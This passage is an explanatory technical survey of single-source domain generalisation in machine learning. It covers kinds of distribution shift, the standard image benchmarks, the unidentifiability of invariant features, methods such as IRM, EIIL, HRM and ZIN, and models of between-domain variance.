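# Generalising from a single training domain: the limits set by data heterogeneity, and why performance varies across datasets

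## Domains, distribution shift and training on a single source

Single-source domain generalisation is the task of training a machine-learning model on data from one source so that it also works on data from sources it was not trained on. In the standard example, an image classifier learns to tell apart photographs of dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people, and then has to classify sketches, cartoons and paintings of the same seven things. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, report that a classifier trained in the ordinary way gets 42.0% of sketches right, 42.7% of cartoons and 54.4% of paintings. Guessing evenly among the seven classes would get about 14%, so some of what the classifier learns from photographs carries over, but far too little to rely on.

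Photographs and sketches are two *domains* here. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021) define a domain by a joint probability distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and labels y. In practice, each distribution usually belongs to one source or one set of recording conditions. Some papers use the term "environment" instead of "domain". The photographs are the *source domain*, which supplies the training data, and the sketches, cartoons and paintings are *target domains*.

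"Ordinarily trained" also has an exact meaning. A loss function ℓ scores how wrong a prediction is, and the *risk* of a model f in a domain is its expected loss there. Nobody can compute that expectation, because it runs over the whole distribution, so training minimises the average loss on the n examples at hand:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. With enough examples, the average loss comes close to the true risk in the source domain, but it isn't guaranteed to be close to the risk in any other domain.

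### Kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distributions from which the training and test data are drawn. The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and the usual names for types of shift depend on which factor changes.

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs P(x) change while the rule P(y|x) that links them to labels stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the case of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
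- *Label shift*: the label frequencies P(y) change while P(x|y) stays the same. Pneumonia is commoner among patients at a lung clinic than at a general practice, but looks the same on an X-ray.
- *Concept shift*: the rule P(y|x) itself changes. Two people receive the same newsletter, and one of them files it as spam.

Definitions of concept shift differ slightly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts any change in P(y|x) as concept shift, whereas the safety-assurance paper also requires P(x) to stay the same. A more serious difficulty is that real shifts seldom involve only one type of change. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too narrow for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a kind of shift that combines the two.

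The move from photographs to sketches is closest to covariate shift, since a drawn dog is still a dog. Knowing that the labelling rule stays the same is of limited help, because sketches differ so much from photographs that a model can fit the rule perfectly on photographs and still follow almost any rule on sketches.

### What data the learner has

Several research problems deal with shift, and they differ mainly in what data the learner may use. With sketches as the target, the set-ups look like this:

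| Setting | Labelled training data | Sketches available in training? | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution generalisation | Photographs | No | New photographs |
| Domain adaptation | Photographs | Yes, often without labels | Sketches |
| Multi-source domain generalisation | Photographs, cartoons, paintings | No | Sketches |
| Single-source domain generalisation | Photographs | No | Sketches |

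*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) specifies that, for the setting in the last row, target data may not be used for alignment, calibration or any kind of adaptation.

The restriction also affects the choice of settings such as the learning rate. With several sources, researchers can hold one domain out and keep the settings that do best on it. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe this method alongside validation on held-out data from the training domains and validation on the target domain itself. They reject target validation for benchmarking because the target data should be unavailable. With one source, there is no second domain to hold out, so researchers can only validate on more photographs, which favours settings that work well on photographs.

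The multi-source problem is older than the single-source one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trace it to work by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011, and *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) also credits a 2011 paper with formulating it. Most of the methods that followed needed several training domains. In 2018 Volpi and colleagues showed that training on adversarially altered copies of a single domain could improve results on other domains. Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, treated "single domain generalization" as a problem in its own right, calling it important but seldom studied. They were interested in it because budgets and privacy rules often stop people from collecting a second domain. The problem is still open. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAPT++*, pose it in the same terms and address it using images from a text-to-image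 generator.

### Two versions of the objective

Doing well on "other domains" can mean two things. Write R_T(f) for the risk of model f in target domain T. If Q is a distribution over the targets that might turn up, one goal is low risk on average:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim Q}\,[R_T(f)]$$

Enomoto (2025), in *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, states the single-source objective as an average of this kind. Qiao and colleagues instead minimise the risk in the worst target within some distance of the source S:

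$$\min_f \; \sup_{T:\, D(S,T) \le \rho} R_T(f)$$

D measures how far apart two domains are, and ρ is the largest distance the designer wants to guard against. A limit like this is necessary because, as Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) explain in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, nobody can solve the worst-case problem from a finite set of training domains without restricting how domains may differ. The limit is hard to set, though. Xu and colleagues point out that a set of possible targets that is too small misses shifts that matter, while one that is too large includes unrealistic images or images that no longer fit their labels.

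Average risk and worst-case risk can rank the same models differently, as they do in Cho and Chunara's results for models trained only on photographs. Their method averages 58.4% accuracy over paintings, cartoons and sketches, against 57.2% for an earlier method, MetaCNN, and owes its lead to a high score on sketches (70.2%). Both methods do worst on cartoons, where theirs gets 48.0% and MetaCNN gets 53.6%, so MetaCNN is better on worst-case risk.

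Eastwood and colleagues criticise both objectives. A model that is good on average can do badly on a large subset of domains, while a model built for the worst case gives up performance to guard against unlikely outcomes. As a compromise, they propose minimising the level of risk that the model stays under with a chosen probability α over domains. Setting α to 1 recovers the worst-case objective, and setting it to 0.5 minimises the median risk across domains. The right choice depends on the use. A good average can be acceptable for sorting holiday pictures, but not for a hospital where the model performs badly.

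Both objectives are defined over target domains, but the learner has data only from S, and ERM on the source minimises neither. Something besides the data has to connect source and target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise argue that in the multi-source problem, without data from the test domain, one must assume that some statistical regularity holds in both training and test domains.

### Invariant and spurious features

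Suppose a model has to identify taxis in street photographs from New York. Yellow paint and a roof sign are both excellent clues there, but in London only the roof sign still marks a taxi. Across these two cities, the roof sign is an *invariant feature*, a property of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. Yellow paint is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the source domain but whose relation to the label changes elsewhere. The link between yellow paint and taxis is still real in New York, so it makes sense for a model that will only be used there to rely on it.

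Whether a feature is invariant also depends on which domains are on the list. If the list included a town where taxis carry no roof sign, the sign would no longer be invariant either.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset that reproduces this situation with known correlations. Its images are handwritten digits, coloured red or blue and sorted into two classes. The digit's correlation with the label is 0.75 in every domain, while the colour's is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 depending on the domain. In the 0.9 domain colour is the better predictor, so a model trained with ERM on that domain alone is likely to rely on it and then perform poorly in the 0.1 domain. For natural images, where nobody sets the correlations by hand, they list texture and background among the spurious cues that models commonly pick up. Photographs from one source cannot by themselves show whether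 the roof sign or the paint is the reliable cue for a taxi.

### Where one domain ends and another begins

The formal definition does not settle how many domains a dataset contains. A mixture of photographs, cartoons and sketches in fixed proportions is itself a probability distribution over inputs and labels, so it qualifies as one domain. Researchers therefore differ in what they count as a single source. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, treat photographs as one domain even though theirs come from three collections. Another benchmark, VLCS, contains only photographs but counts each of its four collections as a domain. In wildlife monitoring, a domain can be a single camera location.

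A dataset's size is also no guide to whether it covers more than one domain. Enomoto describes ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, as data from a single domain. A web-scale collection of captioned images also goes by one name, but may contain photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) adds one style at a time to a base of captioned ImageNet pictures to measure what each contributes to CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text. A training set's name therefore matters less than how much variation it contains (its *heterogeneity*) and whether each example has an *environment label*, a tag recording which domain or condition it came from.

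Pretraining also makes it harder to say which domains are new to a network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz start most of their networks from weights trained on ImageNet. When they train on paintings, cartoons and sketches and test on photographs, ERM reaches 97.8% accuracy, but the network had already seen many photographs during pretraining. In this literature, "single-source" generally describes only the last stage of training.

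### The image benchmarks

Five multi-domain datasets recur in this research, and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still uses all five as representative tests.

The opening example comes from *PACS*, whose four domains are photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Li and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, which are plentiful enough that one could collect more from the target domain, whereas sketches are scarce. *VLCS* combines photographs from four older collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007) that differ in how people gathered and framed the pictures. When Li and colleagues trained on all the other domains instead of on the test domain itself, accuracy fell by an average of 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS.

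*OfficeHome* shows 65 kinds of object as art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. *TerraIncognita* contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations. *WildIng* (2026) places these locations in the semi-arid south-west of the United States and attributes the difficulty of the pictures to bad light at night, motion blur, vegetation in the way and animals too close to the lens. *DomainNet* is by far the largest of the five and covers clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches.

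The table gives their sizes and the ERM accuracy after training on one domain (from Enomoto) and after training on all domains except the target (from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz).

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images | ERM, one source | ERM, all other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4 | 7 | 9,991 | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 4 | 5 | 10,729 | 60.6% | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | 4 | 65 | 15,588 | 53.4% | 67.5% |
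| TerraIncognita | 4 | 10 | 24,788 | 32.2% | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | 6 | 345 | 586,575 | – | 41.2% |

Both sets of results come from ResNet-50 networks, and the columns differ by 14 to 29 points. Variety in the training data may not explain the whole gap, because training on three domains also means training on more images, and the two studies differ in some training details.

Averages like these also hide how much accuracy depends on the source domain. On PACS, *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that ERM's average accuracy on the other three domains was 76.5% after training on cartoons, 70.9% after paintings, 53.1% after sketches and 42.2% after photographs. Some of the deficit for photographs may be an artefact, because photographs tend to be the easiest target for a pretrained network and only the model trained on them is not tested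 on them.

With *ImageNet*, researchers train on the original photographs and test on separate variants with matching categories. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh set of photographs gathered in the same way as the originals, ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, ImageNet-R collects artistic renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of the photographs with those of paintings. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because an existing classifier got them wrong, so low scores on it partly reflect that selection. In Enomoto's tests, a model trained on ImageNet with IPMix, which mixes and alters the training images, scored 77.7% on ImageNet itself, 65.6% on ImageNet-V2, 42.7% on ImageNet-R, 31.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, 11.5% on Stylized-ImageNet and 4.3% on ImageNet-A.

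## Why one domain does not reveal which patterns will transfer

The problem with the New York taxi photographs arises for every training method and every single source. The argument has three premises:

1. A method trained on one source has only samples from the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels in that source. Unlimited samples would reveal this distribution exactly, and nothing beyond it.
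2. Two processes can generate the same P(x, y) and yet differ in which feature keeps its relation to the label elsewhere.
3. A method that receives the same data under both processes returns the same model under both.

The model therefore relies on the wrong feature under at least one of the two processes. In statistical terms, the set of invariant features is *unidentifiable*, because different sets fit the observable distribution equally well. Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on premise 2.

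### An example with two features

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, support premise 2 with a case small enough to work by hand. Each example has a label that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and two features that are also 0 or 1. The features can stand for the shape of a handwritten digit and its colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour matches it 85% of the time. Once the label is fixed, the two matches are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

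- both features match the label: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only shape matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only colour matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

These four numbers and the even split between labels fully specify the joint distribution. Two different processes produce the same four numbers, each drawing half its data from each of two environments.

In the *stable-shape* process, a coin toss decides the shape. The label then matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both environments. Colour is assigned last, and matches the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.

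In the *stable-colour* process, a coin toss decides the colour, and the label matches the colour with probability 0.85 in both environments. The process generates shape last, and shape matches the label with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

| Process | Data | Both match | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable shape | Environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
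| Stable shape | Environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| Stable shape | Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Stable colour | Environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| Stable colour | Environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| Stable colour | Pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

The pooled rows are identical, so nobody who has only the pooled data can tell the processes apart. The same problem arises without pooling, because a single environment in which shape matches 75% of the time and colour 85% has the same four probabilities.

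Choosing the wrong feature can greatly reduce accuracy in the target domain. Suppose the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time there. A classifier that predicts from colour is the best possible one on the training data, at 85%. In the target domain it still gets 85% if colour is stable, but only 10% if shape is. A classifier that predicts from shape gets 75% if shape is stable and 10% if colour is. Hedging by tossing a coin whenever the two features disagree is worse than guessing in both cases, with 42.5% accuracy if shape is stable and 47.5% if colour is.

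### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove that such cases are not rare. Let X_v be the invariant features and X_s the spurious ones in data pooled from several environments, with P(X_s, Y) not zero. Their Theorem 1 states that there is another pair, X_v′ and X_s′, such that:

- X_v′ differs from X_v and includes at least one feature that was spurious, and
- X_v′ and X_s′, together with some noise variables, generate the same joint distribution of inputs and labels.

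The proof rests on the fact that any joint distribution can be factored in more than one order. With one feature of each kind,

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y \mid X_s)\,P(X_v \mid Y, X_s)$$

Read from left to right, this describes drawing the spurious feature first, then the label from it, and then the feature that used to be invariant. Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as invariant features, because the label's distribution given its causes stays the same when anything else changes. The formerly spurious feature is now the cause of the label, so it becomes the invariant one. If there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

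*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In its example, the invariant part of each graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 30% in another. In the pooled data both parts disagree with the label 20% of the time, and swapping their roles would leave that data unchanged.

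These theorems guarantee that a rival process exists, but not that it is plausible. For example, a process in which yellow paint makes a car a taxi, and roof signs only tend to follow, fits the New York photographs. People reject it because they know other things about taxis. The theorems don't rule out using such knowledge, but it has to come from outside the training distribution.

### What environment labels add

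If each example carries an environment label, the two processes in the digit example are easy to tell apart. Under the stable-shape process, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments while colour moves from 80% to 90%. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turns this comparison into a training objective. It seeks a representation Φ of the input on top of which a single classifier w is optimal in every training environment e:

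$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e$$

R^e is the risk in environment e. For the usual loss functions, the constraint requires the expected label, given the value of Φ, to be the same in every environment where that value occurs. Under the stable-shape process, a representation that keeps only shape satisfies this constraint, while one that keeps only colour violates it.

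The constraint puts one optimisation inside another, which is difficult to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1.0 and adds a penalty with weight λ:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The gradient measures whether scaling the model's output up or down would reduce the risk in environment e. If it would, the model is not optimal there, and the penalty rises.

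A regression example from the same paper shows how a second environment can reveal an unstable predictor. X₁ is random noise with variance σ², which differs between environments. Y is X₁ plus further noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1, so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. Predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. Predicting it from X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 when σ² is 10 and 0.976 when σ² is 20. Someone with data only from σ² = 10 would see coefficients of 1 and 0.952 and could not tell from them which would change in another environment.

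With a single training environment, IRM's constraint requires only that the classifier be optimal on that environment. The ERM solution already satisfies this constraint, so the two methods give the same solution.

Environment labels make the problem solvable in principle, though not easy. The proof that IRM finds the right features covers linear models and requires many environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) cites a careful comparison on image tasks in which neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ERM. Comparing environments also exposes a spurious feature only if its relationship to the label differs between them. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example with photographs of cats and dogs from two environments. In both, 90% of cats are in water and 90% of dogs are on grass,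 but the photographer who signs most of the cat pictures in one environment signs most of the dog pictures in the other. Comparing the two shows that the signature is spurious, but the background still looks invariant.

### A test on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues checked the argument on two image datasets. CMNIST is the original Colored MNIST of Arjovsky and colleagues and follows the stable-shape process. Lin and colleagues made MCOLOR by colouring the digits according to the stable-colour process. In each test set the unstable feature matches the label 10% of the time. They compared ERM, IRM with environment labels, and EIIL, a method by Creager and colleagues that infers environments from pooled data. The table gives test accuracy.

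| Method | Environment labels? | CMNIST (shape stable) | MCOLOR (colour stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM relies mainly on colour in both datasets and succeeds only where colour is stable. EIIL ends up relying on shape in both, so it succeeds only where colour is unstable. IRM comes fairly close to the best achievable score on both datasets because it has information that the other two lack. ERM's training accuracy was 86.4% on CMNIST and 86.3% on MCOLOR, so it was impossible to tell from training accuracy which of the two ERM models would collapse in the test domain.

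### More data from the same source

Collecting more data improves the estimates of the four probabilities, but even perfect estimates cannot distinguish the two processes, because the probabilities are exactly the same under both. Creager and colleagues make the same point about Colored MNIST, where ERM would rely on colour even with infinite data.

Splitting a dataset at random doesn't show which patterns will transfer. As Arjovsky and colleagues note, random subsets follow the same distribution, so they are not separate environments in any useful sense. Routine data preparation can also remove useful variation. The MNIST digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the dataset's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass and discards the evidence about what is stable from one writer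 to the next. Collecting more data from the same source helps only if it adds new variation and someone records where each example came from.

### When inductive bias picks the right feature

Every learning method has an *inductive bias*, a preference for some models over others that fit the data equally well. This bias can favour the invariant feature, and papers report good results for several methods trained on pooled data without environment labels. These results are consistent with the theorem because they depend on assumptions that hold in the datasets concerned, so it is useful to know what each method assumes.

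Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) starts from a reference model, usually one trained with ERM, and divides the training examples into two groups so that the model violates the invariance condition as badly as possible. It then trains an invariant learner such as IRM on those groups as if they were real environments. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, this split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one group and those where it disagrees in the other. The spurious feature's relation to the label then reverses between the groups, so the invariant learner drops it.

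On Colored MNIST, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, against 65.5% for IRM with the dataset's own environment labels and 13.8% for ERM. Waterbirds consists of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. There, accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7% with EIIL, and a method that used the true group labels reached 84.6%. EIIL did better on this dataset when its reference model was not fully trained. "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" tentatively attributes this to networks learning easy features such as background colour first, since EIIL needs the reference model to make the mistake of relying on them.

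To test what happens when the reference model makes a different mistake, Creager and colleagues then varied how often the label did not match the digit's shape, which determined whether shape or colour was the better predictor in training. When the mismatch rate was above 20%, ERM learned colour and EIIL performed at least as well as IRM. When it was below 10%, ERM learned shape and did well, while EIIL failed. A reference model hand-coded to use only colour made EIIL work at every setting, but building one requires knowing which feature is spurious.

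ERM in effect assumes that the strongest predictor in the source is stable, whereas EIIL assumes that it is unstable. EIIL therefore discards the strongest predictor on MCOLOR, even though it is the stable one. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) reports that EIIL's inferred groups allowed invariant learning from a single Colored MNIST environment. EIIL's assumption holds there because colour is the stronger predictor in the training environments and is unstable.

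Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM) uses no fixed reference model and alternates between two steps. The first clusters the training examples by how the label relates to the features currently considered unstable, which initially include every feature. The second selects the features whose relation to the label is steady across the clusters and leaves the rest for the next round of clustering. Liu and colleagues assume that some set of features predicts the label in the same way in every environment, and that the relation between the label and the remaining features can change arbitrarily. They also assume that the invariant features are at least as informative when a predictor moves between environments as within one.

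In a simulation where these assumptions held and 95% of the training points came from one environment, HRM's worst error over ten test environments was 0.465. The worst error was 0.472 for IRM with environment labels, 0.608 for ERM and 0.613 for EIIL. In a different simulation by Lin and colleagues, where the spurious correlation in a two-class problem changes over time, HRM scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

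Chen and colleagues try to identify the minimum assumptions needed. Every spurious feature's relation to the label must vary across the training environments ("variation sufficiency"), and the invariant and spurious features must not be equally strongly tied to the label in any environment ("variation consistency"). They write that the second condition resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*, but it is not enough alone. Both processes in that example satisfy it, because colour is the stronger predictor in every environment of both processes. Their method also needs an assistant model that is sensitive to changes of environment, and choosing one requires some idea of what is likely to change.

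### Side information in place of environment labels

Many datasets record something about each example besides the input and label, such as the time or place of collection. Lin and colleagues propose using this side information, Z, to work out environments. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ that assigns examples to K environments on the basis of Z, and trains the model against the most revealing assignment it can find:

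$$\min_{\omega, \Phi}\; \max_{\rho, \{\omega_k\}}\; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k, \Phi) \Big]$$

R is the ordinary average loss, and R_ρ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the loss in inferred environment k. The shared classifier has parameters ω, and a classifier fitted to environment k alone has parameters ω_k. Each bracket measures how much the loss in environment k would fall if it had its own classifier. If that reduction is zero in every environment, the representation Φ is invariant across them.

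Whether this finds the invariant features depends on Z. Write H(Y | ·) for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. Two conditions have to hold:

- *Invariance preserving*: H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v) for every ρ. Once the invariant features are known, no grouping based on Z gives further information about the label.
- *Non-invariance distinguishing*: for each spurious feature there is some ρ for which knowing the group reduces the uncertainty that remains after knowing that feature, by at least a fixed amount. In other words, some grouping exposes each spurious feature.

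Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and that ZIN fails if either is not met. Z therefore cannot be a direct cause or effect of the label. It also cannot be a group chosen freely for each training example, which is how EIIL forms its environments.

In the simulation with a correlation that changes over time, ZIN used the time of each example. When the stable feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the spurious feature's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70%, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. In a test on photographs of faces, ZIN's accuracy rose with the amount of side information. The task was to recognise smiling in data where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender, and ZIN received other annotations, such as "young"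 or "eyeglasses", but not gender. Its worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one annotation, the same as ERM's, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received gender, reached 75.0%.

This is probably the most practical option for someone with a single source, since one hospital's records or one city's photographs often come with dates and locations. However, checking the invariance-preserving condition takes background knowledge, because the condition refers to the invariant features the user is trying to find. The source also has to contain the relevant variation. If yellow paint is an equally good clue in every district and year of the New York photographs, grouping them by district or year will not expose it as spurious.

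Even when the environments are known, it can also be unclear what a method should hold constant across them. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single such rule is valid for every shift. The right rule depends on why a spurious attribute correlates with the label. The label may influence the attribute, both may share a cause, or data selection may have linked them. In general, the observed data cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to specify which one applies. On digits whose colour and rotation both shifted, ERM reached 25.2% accuracy, IRM 39.6%, and a method given each attribute's relationship to the label 54.1%.

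### Rules that agree wherever there are data

In the digit example, training covers every combination of shape and colour, and the difficulty comes from noisy labels and changing correlations. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a similar difficulty remains without noise. The learner receives the correct label for every input in a finite region, knows the list of rules that might have produced the labels, and has to recover the true rule for infinitely many inputs. If two rules on the list agree throughout the region, the learner gets the same data whichever one is true, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. For this reason, a model that adds five-digit numbers perfectly can fail on six-digit numbers.

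Yang and colleagues prove that neither a short list of rules nor a large training region is enough to solve the problem. For any list of more than two yes/no rules, and any number M, there is a set of M training inputs from which no learner can recover every rule on the list. To see why, take three of the rules. At every input, at least two of them agree, because there are only two possible answers. There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Any M of those inputs can serve as a training set on which a learner cannot tell the two rules apart.

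The obstacle remains even if we allow small errors and random sampling. For any list of three or more rules, there is a training distribution with infinitely many possible inputs on which every learner fails in the following sense. At every sample size, the learner's error on at least one of the rules exceeds a fixed amount at least half the time. This happens because the distribution never produces the inputs on which the rules differ. If every input has some chance of appearing in training and the list is finite, one sample size is enough for all the rules.

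These are worst-case results about a badly chosen training region, and they don't show that photographs or one hospital's patients are such a region. There are also positive results for cases where the order in which regions become available is fixed in advance. For any finite list of rules, the data available by some finite stage are enough to identify the true one. Yang and colleagues cite an example for finite automata, which are simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. If a machine has at most q states, its outputs on all strings up to length 2q − 2 determine its outputs on every longer string. This guarantee depends on the ordering by length as much as on the machines. With the same family of rules and another ordering, such as by difficulty, the number of stages needed can be arbitrarily larger.

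## How many domains a learner needs, and when one is enough

The identification argument is about whether a learner can find the right pattern at all. We can use a small statistical model to work out the average error in a new domain, and whether more data or more domains would reduce it.

### Between-domain variance

Suppose the task is to predict the effect of a treatment at a hospital that has supplied no data. Hospital j's effect, b_j, is a common value μ plus a deviation u_j with mean zero and variance t². This t² is the *between-domain variance*. Each of k hospitals supplies n observations of its own effect, and each observation includes noise e_ij with mean zero and variance s². All the deviations and noise terms are independent. The natural prediction for the new hospital is the average ȳ of all kn observations, which misses by

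$$b_{\text{new}} - \bar y = u_{\text{new}} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} u_j - \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{j}\sum_{i} e_{ij}$$

The three terms are independent and have mean zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$t^2 + \frac{t^2}{k} + \frac{s^2}{kn} = t^2\Big(1 + \frac{1}{k}\Big) + \frac{s^2}{kn}$$

The first t² comes from the new hospital's own deviation, which the other hospitals' data give no information about. The t²/k arises because the average of the k hospitals may differ from the average of hospitals in general. Only the last term, the sampling noise, depends on n. With t² = 0.09 and s² = 1, the errors are as follows.

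| Domains | Observations in each | Total observations | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.1900 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1801 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.1090 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0991 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.0910 |

Collecting a hundred times as much data from one hospital reduces the error by about 5%, while spreading the original 100 observations over ten hospitals reduces it by 43%. More data from one domain cannot remove between-domain variance, so the error never falls below 2t², or 0.18. Adding domains can bring it down towards t², but going below that requires data from the new hospital. For estimating the common value μ, one observation from each of 13 hospitals is better than unlimited data from a single hospital.

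Tests within the source hospital do not reveal the problem. The expected squared error in estimating that hospital's own effect is s²/n, which is 0.01 with 100 observations and 0.0001 with 10,000. Data from one hospital also cannot provide an estimate of t², the variance across hospitals, because that requires at least two hospitals.

Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019), in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, analyse the general form of this model, with several predictors, each with a shared coefficient and possibly a study-specific deviation from it. They compare fitting one regression to the merged data with fitting one regression per study and averaging the predictions. Merging is better when the deviations are small, and averaging is better above a certain level of heterogeneity. For a single normally distributed predictor with variance v, and many studies of n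 observations each, the two methods perform equally well when the between-study variance t² is s²/((n − 2)v). With s² = 1, v = 1 and n = 100, this threshold is about 0.01, so a t² of 0.09 would favour averaging.

Real data can show the same kind of excess variation. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, used five years of daily sales of 50 items at ten shops, and compared the first shop's averages with those of each other shop. If every shop had the same distribution, the standardised differences would follow a standard normal distribution. The actual differences were roughly normal but more spread out than sampling noise would make them. Zhang and Rothenhäusler model this by treating the source as a copy of the target in which small regions of the data have randomly gained or lost probability. An average of n source observations then has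 a variance of about (1/n + δ²)V, where V is the variance of a single observation in the target and δ² measures the strength of the shift. If δ² is 0.001, a thousand observations bring the variance down to 0.002V, and more data can't bring it below 0.001V. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) similarly splits the gap between source and target estimates into sampling error in each dataset, which shrinks with more data, and a random shift between the two populations, which doesn't.

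These models assume that the new domain resembles a random draw from the same collection as the old ones. If only large teaching hospitals share data, the variance among them may be of little use for predicting a classifier's error at a rural clinic. The models also describe average error, whereas a hospital may want assurance that a classifier will work almost everywhere it could be used.

### The domain shattering dimension

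In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao study that stronger goal. A learner receives data from k domains drawn at random from a distribution over a family of domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a classifier whose error is at most τ in all but a fraction γ of domains from that distribution. The *domain sample complexity* is the smallest k that makes this possible. They assume that some classifier in the class has an error at least α below τ in every domain. They make no other assumption about how the domains are related.

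Their answer adapts the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of yes/no classifiers is. A class *shatters* a set of points if its classifiers can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, classifiers that answer "yes" above some cut-off on a line have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but they cannot answer "yes" for the lower of two points and "no" for the higher.

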